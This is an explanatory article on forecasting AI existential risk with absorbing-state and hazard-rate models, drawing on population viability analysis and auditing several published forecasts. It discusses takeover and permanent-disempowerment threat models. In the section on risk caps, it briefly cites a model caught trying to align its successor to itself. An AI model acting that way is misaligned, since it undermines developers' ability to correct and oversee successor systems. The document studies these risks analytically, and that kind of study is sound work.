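# Modelling irreversible catastrophe as an absorbing state in AI risk forecasts

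## Absorbing states, hazard rates and extinction risk: what the reader needs first

An absorbing state is a condition that a process can enter but never leave. The term comes from probability theory, and ecologists apply it to the extinction of a population. Some researchers now model the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence in the same way, because human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI would also be irreversible. A forecast that includes such a state must account for how a small monthly risk accumulates over time.

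### A state with no exit

A gambler who has lost half his money can keep playing and perhaps win it back, but one who has lost all of it cannot. An exercise in the LibreTexts chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* describes a prisoner, Smith, who has 3 dollars and needs 8 for bail. A guard agrees to bet with him, and Smith wins each bet with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses his stake. Every fortune from 1 to 7 dollars is a transient state, which the process can leave and from which absorption remains possible. Zero and 8 dollars are absorbing states because the betting stops at either one. Smith makes bail with a probability of about 10% if he stakes one dollar at a time, and about 26% if he stakes as much as he usefully can each time, because with the odds against him he does better by making fewer bets.

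Now suppose that Smith bets one dollar at a time and would lose three bets, then win three. If the guard gave him credit, he would end where he began, with 3 dollars. Without credit, he is out after the third loss and never gets to make the three winning bets. The order of events therefore matters as well as their total. A state is absorbing when there is no way back from it, so a loan would turn ruin into a very bad transient state.

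A Markov chain is a process that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A state is absorbing if the probability of staying there is 1. If a chain has finitely many states and can reach an absorbing state from each of them, it is certain to be absorbed eventually. LibreTexts proves this by choosing a number of steps, m, over which the chain avoids absorption with probability at most p, wherever it starts, where p is less than 1. The probability of avoiding absorption is then at most p² over 2m steps and p³ over 3m steps, so it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

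Modellers also want to know when absorption will happen, since "in the long run" can mean a long time or a short one. The first-passage time is the time at which a fluctuating quantity first reaches a given threshold. Smith's ruin, for example, is the first passage of his fortune to zero. In another example from the same chapter, a man wanders at random, one block at a time, along a four-block street with his home at one end and a bar at the other. Starting from the middle, he takes four steps on average to reach either end. Half of these walks end after two steps, but a few long ones raise the average. The average first-passage time can therefore be much later than the time by which absorption is as likely as not to have happened.

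### From a hazard rate to a probability

When no visible quantity is moving towards a threshold, a modeller can describe the danger directly with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the outcome happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of rules for slowing AI development, uses a hazard rate for an irreversible loss of human control. Because the rate assumes the outcome has not happened yet, each month's hazard applies only to the probability that the world has avoided it so far.

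Write S(t) for the survival probability, the probability that the outcome has not happened by time t, and λ(t) for the hazard rate. Over a very short interval dt, the survival probability falls by λ(t) × S(t) × dt. Adding up these proportional losses gives S = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The probability that the outcome has happened by then is the remainder:

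P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of the event happening within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because each later month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. The difference is small over one year but becomes large over longer periods, since H can grow without limit while a probability cannot exceed 1.

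The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur per month, and gives 1% as an example. A steady hazard of 1% per month accumulates as follows.

| Time spent at 1% a month | Cumulative hazard (H) | Probability that the outcome has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 year | 0.12 | 11% |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 45% |
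| 10 years | 1.20 | 70% |
| 25 years | 3.00 | 95% |

In every row, a world that has avoided the outcome so far faces a one-period risk of about 1% over the next month. The last column gives the cumulative probability, which is the probability that the outcome has happened by a stated date. It rises even though the monthly risk stays the same. The average wait for the outcome is 100 months, but the cumulative probability passes one half after 69 months.

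The example cap applies to each company, and hazards from several sources add up. If four companies (an invented number) were each at the cap, the total hazard would be 4% a month, and the probability of catastrophe within the year would be about 38%.

A hazard rate can change over time, and how it changes greatly affects the probability of eventual catastrophe. In another invented example, the rate starts at 1% a month and shrinks by a twentieth every month. However long the process runs, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.20, so the probability that the catastrophe ever happens stays below about 18%. The theorem about certain absorption does not apply here because it assumes fixed transition probabilities. An absorbing state makes eventual catastrophe certain only if the hazard rate stays high enough for the cumulative hazard to grow without limit.

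The hazard can also be concentrated at the end of a period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify agreements on AI restraint, assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed through the takeoff period. Gan, who uses the same figure, defines that period as the time between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and *Agreements Have a Clock* places three quarters of this in the last three months. By the formula, the chance of catastrophe before those months is about 29%, and a world that reaches them still faces a chance of about 65%. Getting through the earlier months safely therefore leaves most of the hazard ahead. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, where it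 is based on the group's judgement rather than measurement.

### Population viability analysis

Conservation biologists have been estimating the risk of an irreversible outcome since the late 1970s. Their method, population viability analysis (PVA), estimates a population's probability of extinction within a stated time from a model fitted to data. The need for it came partly from the National Forest Management Act of 1976, which called for viable populations of native vertebrates in the US National Forests and so required someone to assess viability (Reed 2003, *Population Viability Analysis*, a review of a book of that name). Biologists already had models that projected a population forward at fixed rates of birth and death. The ecologist Mark Shaffer added chance to such a model while studying the grizzly bears of Yellowstone National Park. Beissinger and Westphal (1998), in *On the Use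 of Demographic Models of Population Viability*, say his simulation was new because it produced probabilities of extinction. Shaffer (1983), in *Determining Minimum Viable Population Sizes for the Grizzly Bear*, concluded that 35 to 70 bears were the smallest population with a 95% probability of surviving at least 100 years.

A population viability analysis (PVA) involves choosing a model, fitting it to data and using it to predict the risk of extinction (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010, *Stochastic models of population extinction*). In the most common kind, according to Beissinger and Westphal, a computer draws birth and survival rates at random for each year, projects the population forward 50, 100 or more years, and repeats this 500 to 1,000 times. The share of runs that end at zero is the estimated probability of extinction. Modellers often also count the runs that end below a quasi-extinction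 threshold, a low but non-zero level at which they treat the population as lost, and they may report the average or median year of extinction. Managers use the results to choose between conservation measures. For example, the textbook chapter *What Is Population Viability Analysis* describes loggerhead turtles on the coast of the southeastern United States, where people trampled eggs on beaches and adult turtles drowned in fishing nets. The models showed that even perfect protection of the eggs would not reverse the decline, but that escape devices in the nets could.

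Two main kinds of chance variation can drive a population extinct even when its average trend looks healthy. Demographic noise affects individuals independently and averages out in large populations, whereas environmental noise, such as a drought, affects all individuals together and does not average out. These definitions follow Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, who also showed that a large population is much better protected against demographic noise than against environmental noise. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, notes that a population that only holds steady is certain to die out eventually, and that even one growing on average could die out through a run of bad luck.

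Ovaskainen and Meerson call extinction an absorbing state and find that even a population well able to replace itself reaches it with probability one. This seems to go further than the previous account, but the two agree because the models Ovaskainen and Meerson discuss include a carrying capacity, a limit on how many animals the habitat can support. The population therefore never grows large enough to be safe from a run of bad luck. A population that can grow without limit becomes safer as it grows, so its hazard falls and its cumulative hazard can level off, in which case extinction is not certain. The two cases differ in the same way as the steady 1% a month and the shrinking one.

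For a bounded population, asking whether it will ever die out is of little use, so ecologists ask whether it will die out within a stated horizon, and the answer can change sharply with the horizon chosen. *What Is Population Viability Analysis* reports that Shaffer found the Yellowstone grizzlies likely to last 100 years and much less likely to last 300. Standards of viability also depend heavily on the horizon. Lande mentions two, a 95% probability of persisting for 100 years and a 99% probability of persisting for 1,000. At a constant hazard, the first allows an extinction risk of about 0.05% a year and the second about 0.001%, making the second about fifty times stricter. A hazard of 1% a month would reach the first standard's 5% limit in about five months. Biology does not determine which standard is right, and Reed suggests that the definition of viability may come down to how much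 risk society is willing to take.

### Why the question arises for AI

After most AI failures, someone can still fix the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Developers can study these incidents and change their systems. Humanity could eventually recover even from what the chapter calls catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. The chapter uses "existential" for risks that allow no recovery. After an existential catastrophe, humanity could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

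A recoverable disaster is a transient state, and it may even lower the later hazard if people learn the right lesson from it. An unrecoverable outcome ends the process, so no one can learn from it afterwards, and a forecaster therefore has to distinguish the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does this by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it then leads to a permanent loss.

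Ecologists can test extinction models more easily than AI forecasters can. Even when the loss of one population is final, animals may survive elsewhere, and biologists can study them and sometimes use them to restock the empty habitat. Researchers have even let laboratory populations die out repeatedly to check their models' predictions, in work that Reed describes. There is only one human civilisation, so no one can test an estimate of its extinction risk through repeated trials. Nor does anyone appear to have published a population viability analysis of AI outcomes. The mathematics of absorption applies equally to AI because it doesn't depend on what the states represent. But the methods for estimating the numbers were developed for animals that biologists can count, and each needs checking before anyone relies on it for AI.

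By the end, the reader should be able to identify which outcome an AI catastrophe forecast treats as permanent, what period the forecast covers, and what hazard rate its headline probability implies. They should also be able to build a small model with an absorbing state, judge whether the evidence can support its numbers, and use the model to compare policies.

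## Define the outcome that cannot be undone

A model with an absorbing state needs a rule for deciding whether an imagined future has entered that state. The phrase "AI catastrophe" is too vague to be that rule. Two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen this century and still give different probabilities of catastrophe, because only one of them counts a ten-year collapse of the world economy. A usable definition has to state what people would lose, by what date, and why they could never get it back.

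### Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts any of three endpoints as an unrecoverable outcome. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, though people might remain numerous and prosperous.

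Each definition excludes outcomes that a forecaster might carelessly include. Extinction occurs only when the last human dies, so a disaster that kills billions does not count while anyone survives, even if the survivors are too few to reproduce. A collapse that lasts for centuries can still be recoverable, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment if people can take those decisions back in practice. A legal right to do so is not enough, because a hospital, for example, might keep the right to switch off an AI system after losing the staff who could do the system's work.

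### Counting the futures

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the paper's accounting. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures up to 2100, AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe in 200, so the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Humanity avoids all three permanent endpoints in 180 of those 200, so the chance of avoiding them given a catastrophe, which the paper writes as Q, is 90%. The other 20 futures end in permanent loss.

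The remaining 800 futures contain no such catastrophe, but people could still lose their influence through slow institutional change. Suppose that this happens in 16 of them, or 2%. The total is then:

P(unrecoverable outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(unrecoverable outcome without catastrophe)

= 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.016 = 3.6%

A forecaster who stops after the multiplication gets 2%, and has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that gradual disempowerment cannot happen.

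Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints, and separate estimates for each are not enough to determine it. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 98% chance of avoiding extinction, a 95% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 94% chance of avoiding disempowerment. If the endpoints are independent, Q is the product of these, 87.5%, but they probably share causes. Q could be as low as 87%, if no future includes more than one of them, or as high as 94%, if extinction and collapse happen only in futures that also count as disempowered.

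The paper also warns against judging a policy by Q alone. Suppose better safeguards prevent 150 of the recoverable catastrophes but only 5 of the unrecoverable ones, perhaps because ordinary failures are easier to catch. The 155 futures that now avoid catastrophe have the same 2% rate of gradual disempowerment as the other futures without one, so about 3 of them end that way.

| Invented futures, out of 1,000 | Before | After |
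|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, then recovery | 180 | 30 |
| Catastrophe, then permanent loss | 20 | 15 |
| Permanent loss without catastrophe | 16 | 19 |
| No catastrophe and no permanent loss | 784 | 936 |
| Q | 90% | 67% |
| Probability of an unrecoverable outcome | 3.6% | 3.4% |

The safeguards reduce both the number of catastrophes and the total risk, but they look harmful if judged by Q alone, because a catastrophe is now much more likely to be final. Total risk falls only slightly because the futures in which the safeguards prevent a catastrophe still face the gradual route. If 5% of those futures were lost through that route instead of 2%, the same safeguards would raise total risk slightly, from 6.0% to 6.3%. This odd result depends on the assumption that a society that recovers from a catastrophe stays safe until 2100, and a modeller should decide whether to believe that.

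### One survey question, several outcomes

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most of them work on these risks, so the figures are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

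Their comments show that they were not all estimating the same thing. One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it, even with no present-day humans around. Another reserved the term for a future that keeps few or none of humanity's values, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of them. A third put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

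If people willingly handed the world to AI successors who share their values, and could never take it back, humanity would have permanently lost its influence under the endpoint definitions above, but two of these respondents would probably record no disempowerment. Some of the spread from 5% to 95% may therefore reflect different definitions as well as different expectations. Anyone converting the 25% into a yearly hazard rate first needs to decide which outcome it refers to.

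### Sudden and gradual routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of AI-generated disinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment have left societies fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

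Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is so interconnected that a local failure can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a larger collapse but a weaker reason to expect a permanent one, since the pandemic reached nearly every country and their economies still recovered.

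*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to irreversible catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Workers earn the wages that they spend as consumers, taxpayers fund governments, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI takes over these roles, strikes, votes and protests may no longer have much effect. The change could then be permanent, because people would have lost the means to reverse it. The paper covers outcomes of very different severity. Under relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but no longer direct the economy or the state. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. A forecast should specify whether relative disempowerment counts as a catastrophe.

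Both processes are gradual, but they belong in different parts of the calculation. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route ends in a collapse, so it falls under the catastrophe term. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could run to completion without a collapse. A modeller who adds a separate allowance for "gradual risk" might therefore count Kasirzadeh's route twice.

A gradual route also makes the date of the outcome ambiguous. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 40% chance that humanity would cede control to AI in the 2030s in a way that led to extinction, with the last people dying in the 2040s. A model that records absorption at the last death puts it about a decade later than one that records it when control becomes unrecoverable, and only the earlier date helps someone decide when to act.

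Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, even though people organise, governments change course, and conflict over AI could redirect or reverse the trend. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along a worsening path, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing economic power to weaken political resistance. But neither account shows how much resistance would be needed to reverse the process.

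A gradual model should therefore allow steps back as well as forward, and make only the region beyond the point of no return absorbing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this distinction. It treats humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset its goals, and describes the loss of that capacity as potentially irreversible only in extreme scenarios. The term "loss of control" on its own may therefore describe a temporary state.

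### Why ecologists stop counting above zero

Ecologists also have to decide when a decline has become final. Many use a quasi-extinction threshold rather than a population of zero. Ginzburg et al., in *Density Dependence and Assessment of Extinction Risks*, credit the term to work published in 1982 and use it for any fall below a specified level, including extinction.

Part of the reason is that very small populations suffer from inbreeding, demographic noise and the Allee effect, in which the growth rate falls at low numbers, for example because butterflies cannot find mates. The Allee effect can create a threshold below which decline causes further decline. *Can Ingestion of Lead Shot and Poisons Change Population Trends*, a study of partridges, buzzards and red kites, uses models that omit these effects, so it estimates the chance that a population falls below a threshold, instead of the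 smaller chance that the last bird dies.

Some models also need an extinction threshold above zero because a shrinking population approaches zero but never reaches it. *The critical domain size of stochastic population models* therefore counts any population below one individual as extinct. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* reports that recent reviews and recovery plans favour quasi-extinction risk as the more robust measure.

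The choice of threshold can greatly change the estimated risk. Semmens, Semmens and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-extinction risk and population targets*, studied the monarch butterflies that winter in Mexico, which biologists measure by the area of forest they cover. Nobody knows how small the population can become before the migration is doomed. The monarch specialists on the team favoured a threshold of at least 0.05 hectares, and most preferred one near 0.25. The team tried thresholds from 0.25 down to 0.01 hectares, the size of the smallest colony on record, and the estimated risk over 20 years ranged from 16% to 62% (the paper's abstract gives 11% to 57%). An earlier study had estimated a risk of about 5% over a century, but it counted the population as lost only below 1,000 butterflies, which would cover about a quarter of a square metre. Semmens and colleagues attribute the gap partly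 to that low threshold.

The choice of threshold sometimes matters less. *Life‐history strategy and extinction risk in the warm desert perennial spring ephemeral*, a study of a desert plant, sets the threshold at 200 plants and seeds, which it describes as conservative but arbitrary. Raising the threshold barely changed the estimated risk, though lowering it a long way did. A modeller can find out how much the choice matters only by running the model with several thresholds.

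Ecologists also use the term for two different things. Semmens and colleagues mean a population size at which the loss of the migration becomes inevitable, which is an absorbing state. Others mean a level that managers choose as a cause for concern. The population can rise above that level again, so treating it as final will overstate the risk of permanent loss.

### A threshold for human influence

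An AI counterpart would need a measurable quantity. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that people create. They don't specify where the tipping points lie.

Another candidate, purely as an illustration, is the share of essential services that people could keep running for a month without AI. Zero would correspond to extinction, but problems would start well above zero, similar to an Allee effect. Once only a few engineers could run a power grid by hand, they would have to both operate it and train their successors, and each retirement would make both jobs harder.

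*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity. This threshold would move as AI capability grows and delegation deepens. The definition leaves open whether exceptional measures, such as wartime mobilisation, could still rebuild that capacity.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, express a similar idea in equations. They write H for human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D for the share of work that people delegate to AI:

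dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left side is the rate at which human capability changes. The first term on the right is learning, which requires practice on work that people haven't delegated and goes faster when they already have some skill. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation. In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability stays above 0.8 while AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts, but drops to 0.16 when AI reaches 90%. It falls most steeply at about 85%. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn from nothing, so they call the collapsed state "near-absorbing".

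Park and colleagues put the recovery time at roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. Their equation gives a much shorter time if people stop delegating completely, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Capability then climbs from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. So in this model, people stay in the collapsed state mainly because they keep delegating. Park and colleagues fitted the equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries as internet use spread, but no country's scores came near collapse, so the data cannot show what happens beyond the threshold.

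### Can anyone observe permanence?

It may be impossible to recognise a permanent outcome on the day it begins. Extinction is clear enough, but the other two endpoints depend on what happens afterwards. By the benchmark measure that Park and colleagues use, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed their threshold in March 2023, yet human capability did not visibly collapse. The threshold may be wrong, or the collapse may take decades, and an observer at the time could not have told which. Waiting does not fully settle the matter because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A forecaster who has estimated non-recovery by 2100 should therefore report that estimate without calling the outcome permanent.

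The modeller can replace strict permanence with a threshold and a chance of returning above it. Let r be the yearly rate at which a society below the threshold escapes. Its probability of escaping within T years is 1 − e^(−rT). If r is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of escape is about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. The state is therefore nearly absorbing over a century but clearly transient over a millennium. Setting r to zero restores strict permanence, so the modeller can run both versions and compare them.

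We could then call disempowerment permanent if, by the end of 2100, human institutions have been unable for ten years to overturn major decisions made by AI systems, and have less than a 5% chance of regaining that ability over the following century. The second condition corresponds to an r of about 0.05% a year or less. These figures are invented too, and "major decisions" would need a list. A computer could check both conditions in every simulated future, but an observer in 2100 could check only the first, so the sceptic is right that nobody can measure r in advance. Two forecasters who disagree about whether an outcome is "permanent" can still state their disagreement as a number and see how much it changes the result.

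### When civilisation can rebuild

In some models, civilisational collapse is a transient state. One family of Markov chains divides history into technological stages, starting with a bare struggle for survival and moving through preindustrial and industrial society to a "time of perils", in which people can destroy their civilisation but have no self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. The later stages are settlements on several planets and then around other stars. Only extinction and the interstellar stage, which represents lasting safety, are absorbing. A collapse returns civilisation to an earlier stage, from which it may advance again.

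Rebuilding today's level of technology would return people to the time of perils, possibly with less coal, oil and phosphorus than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation in that period has a 60% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse. After a collapse, it has an 80% chance of rebuilding. If it rebuilds, it has a 40% chance of reaching safety and gets no third attempt. Its chance of reaching safety is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 70%, at the start, and 0.80 × 0.40, or 32%, just after a collapse. The collapse reduces the chance of lasting safety by more than half, even though most collapsed civilisations rebuild. A forecaster who counted every rebuilt civilisation as a full recovery would miss this loss.

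These chains represent AI only crudely. They treat a takeover by misaligned AI as equivalent to extinction and have no separate state for people who survive without power, so a forecaster interested in disempowerment would have to add one. The transition probabilities are also guesses. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* says this of its own calculators and warns against taking any single output too seriously. The calculators can still expose hidden assumptions. For instance, a funder who pays only to prevent extinction has implicitly judged that the same money would do less for humanity's long-term prospects if spent on preventing smaller catastrophes.

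## Find out what an existing forecast assumes

Forecasts of AI's future rarely list all their assumptions, so the reader usually has to work them out. Three questions are enough for a first check. Can the process in the forecast end permanently? If so, how does the risk of that vary over time? Which events would raise or lower that risk?

Most forecasts fall into one of three kinds. A trend line extends a measured quantity, such as AI capability or the number of reported incidents, and has no absorbing state. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, is about such trend lines. A hazard curve, such as the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes absorption and gives the danger at each date, but chance events along the way do not affect that danger. A single elicited probability is the number that someone gives when asked, such as the median of 25% in the 2026 summit survey.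 It also includes absorption, but it covers the whole period up to a deadline and does not show how the risk is spread over that period.

| Forecast | Can the process end for good? | When is the danger? | What changes the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line (*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*) | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Hazard curve (*Agreements Have a Clock*) | Yes | Given for every month | Planned changes in capability and safety research |
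| Single probability (2026 summit survey) | Yes | Some time before 2100 | Not stated |

### Only survivors can plot the trend

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers a common objection to forecasts of rapid AI progress, that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape. The essay accepts this but argues that people tend to predict the flattening too early. It suggests that someone who doesn't know what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, that means roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. This is a kind of hazard model, but the event it describes is a change in the shape of the curve, and people will still be there to record data afterwards whichever side is right.

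*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues against an explosive take-off on the grounds that AI performance has followed predictable power laws in computing power and data, with no sudden transition. Smooth progress is some evidence against a jump in capability, at least within the range that people have measured. It is much weaker evidence against irreversible catastrophe, which could happen without such a jump.

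In an invented example, output grows by exactly 5% a year in each of 1,000 worlds, and each world has a 2% chance per year of an unrecoverable outcome. After 100 years, about 133 worlds remain (1,000 × 0.98^100). A statistician in any of them who fits a trend to the century's data will find steady growth of 5% a year. If the yearly chance of an unrecoverable outcome were 5%, only about six worlds would remain, and their statisticians would find the same trend.

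The surviving worlds have each grown about 130-fold. If we count the ruined worlds as zero, average output across the original 1,000 has grown about 17-fold, or 2.9% a year. More than half of the worlds were ruined within 35 years. Someone who extends the 5% line is forecasting what happens if the world survives, and still needs to say how likely survival is.

The example assumes that ruin strikes without warning. If worlds slowed down before they failed, some survivors would have slowed down and recovered, and their statisticians could learn from those episodes. But a steady record among survivors is not unusual. Dickman and Vidigal (2002), in *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state*, studied processes in which something prevents unlimited growth. In a large class of them, the statistics of the surviving runs settle to constant values even as the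 probability of survival keeps falling. Incident counts are similarly limited, because a database can include only events that left someone to report them. Whether survival is itself evidence of low risk is a separate question.

### Fitting a hazard to two judgements

*Agreements Have a Clock* does include the possibility of ruin. It measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, which a lab at full speed reaches in 18 months. As capability rises by a small amount dF, the cumulative hazard rises by:

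a × e^(cF) × dF

The number c determines how quickly the danger grows with capability. The study assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which makes the upper half three times as dangerous as the lower. On an exponential curve, that ratio is e^(c/2), so c is 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2. A small advance at the top of the scale is then nine times as dangerous as an equal one at the bottom.

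The number a sets the overall level of the hazard. A 75% probability of catastrophe requires a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and the area under e^(cF) between 0 and 1 is about 3.64, so a is 1.39 / 3.64, or 0.38. Capability also advances about 28 times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, so in calendar time the hazard rate climbs from about 0.005 a month to about 1.2 a month. A hazard rate can be greater than 1, and if this one lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70%.

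The study uses a second target, a 40% probability of catastrophe, to work out how much safety research helps. Safety knowledge, S, grows steadily, and the model multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). In this scenario, the lab stops at F = 0 for 12 months, continues its safety research, and then follows the same path as before. To meet the target, the cumulative hazard must be about 0.51. About 0.02 of this builds up during the pause, all of it state hazard, which accrues with time spent at a capability level. Step hazard accrues with each advance, so it stops when the lab does. The other 0.49 is the original 1.39 reduced to 36%. A year of research achieves that reduction if S grows by 0.086 a month, since e^(−12 × 0.086) ≈ 0.36.

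The model's exact match to both targets is no evidence that it is right, because each target was used to set one unknown and no target is left to test the result. Both targets are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which acknowledges great uncertainty about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges this and describes its numbers as a scenario. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

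The 40% also means something different in the model. The AI Futures Project gave that figure for its proposed monthly cap on risk, under which outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company incurs. Such a system would reward companies for responding to warnings. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, for example, it could withdraw the model and wait until it had good safeguards. The fitted version replaces this system with a fixed pause at the start, during which no company detects such warnings. The model's figure for the productivity of safety research may therefore include some of the benefit of responding to them.

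A reader can audit a model like this by changing a target, such as the risk of catastrophe at full speed, and seeing which conclusions change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of hazard to study a lab that takes computing power from its customers and uses it for safety, especially in the early months. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the model starts from the lower full-speed risk. The benefit depends heavily on the target, but the paper's main result, a rule for whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power, is the same in both cases.

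The result in *Agreements Have a Clock* is more fragile. The paper calculates when two rival countries would both find a pause agreement worth keeping. With the 75% target and the scenario's own risks, the answer is from about month 6 to month 10 of the pause. With a 25% target, the agreement stops being worth keeping within days of the start.

### One probability, several timetables

Some elicited forecasts give a deadline but no probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Any hazard above zero fits that forecast. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues obtained both a deadline and a probability from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe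 caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.12%.

Even a forecast with several steps may not model when they happen. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* multiplies six estimates, such as the probability that people deploy misaligned systems and the probability that humanity then fails to stop them. With expert reviewers' estimates, the median result is 9.15%. Users choose a deadline (2070 by default) before they enter their own estimates, but the calculation doesn't use the date.

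If we assume for now that everyone meant the same outcome, the summit survey's 25% before 2100 shows how much timing matters. A 25% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.75), or about 0.288. Spread evenly over the 74 years from the survey to 2100, this is about 0.4% a year. If it is spread evenly over only ten of those years, it is about 2.9% a year during that decade and zero otherwise.

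| How 25% by 2100 might arise | Hazard while the danger lasts | Chance of the outcome by 2036 | Chance after 2050, for a world that gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant danger | 0.4% a year | 4% | 18% |
| All danger in 2026–2036 | 2.9% a year | 25% | 0% |
| All danger in 2040–2050 | 2.9% a year | 0% | 0% |

The best action differs between these timetables. If the danger is constant, a government could spend 20 years setting up an inspectorate and still have nearly three quarters of the danger ahead of it. The inspectorate would have to keep working until 2100. A brief measure would achieve little, since removing all the danger for one year lowers the total risk only from 25% to 24.7%.

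If the danger falls between 2026 and 2036, the same inspectorate would open ten years too late, but removing one year's danger would lower the total to 22.8%, more than seven times the benefit. If the danger falls in the 2040s, there is time to prepare, and a pause today would help only if people used it to do so. All of this assumes that the measure removes a year's danger altogether. A pause that only delayed the ten dangerous years by one year would leave the total at 25%.

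Converting to a yearly rate also helps compare forecasts with different deadlines. The reviewers' 9.15% by 2070, counted from their reviews in 2022, is about 0.2% a year if the danger is constant. That is half the summit survey's rate, though the original probabilities differ by nearly a factor of three. The forecasts don't cover exactly the same outcomes, so even the yearly rates are only roughly comparable.

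A forecaster can reduce the ambiguity by giving probabilities for several dates. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI-based forecasting systems read-only access to the leading labs' code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the chance of specific dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current and planned research continued. Suppose the estimates were 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% (invented figures). Dividing the increase in cumulative hazard between successive dates by the number of months between them gives the average monthly hazard, which would be about 1% in the first month, 1.5% in the next two, 2.2% in the three after that and 4.2% in the last six. A regulator could see that the hazard was rising, which the 30% alone would not show.

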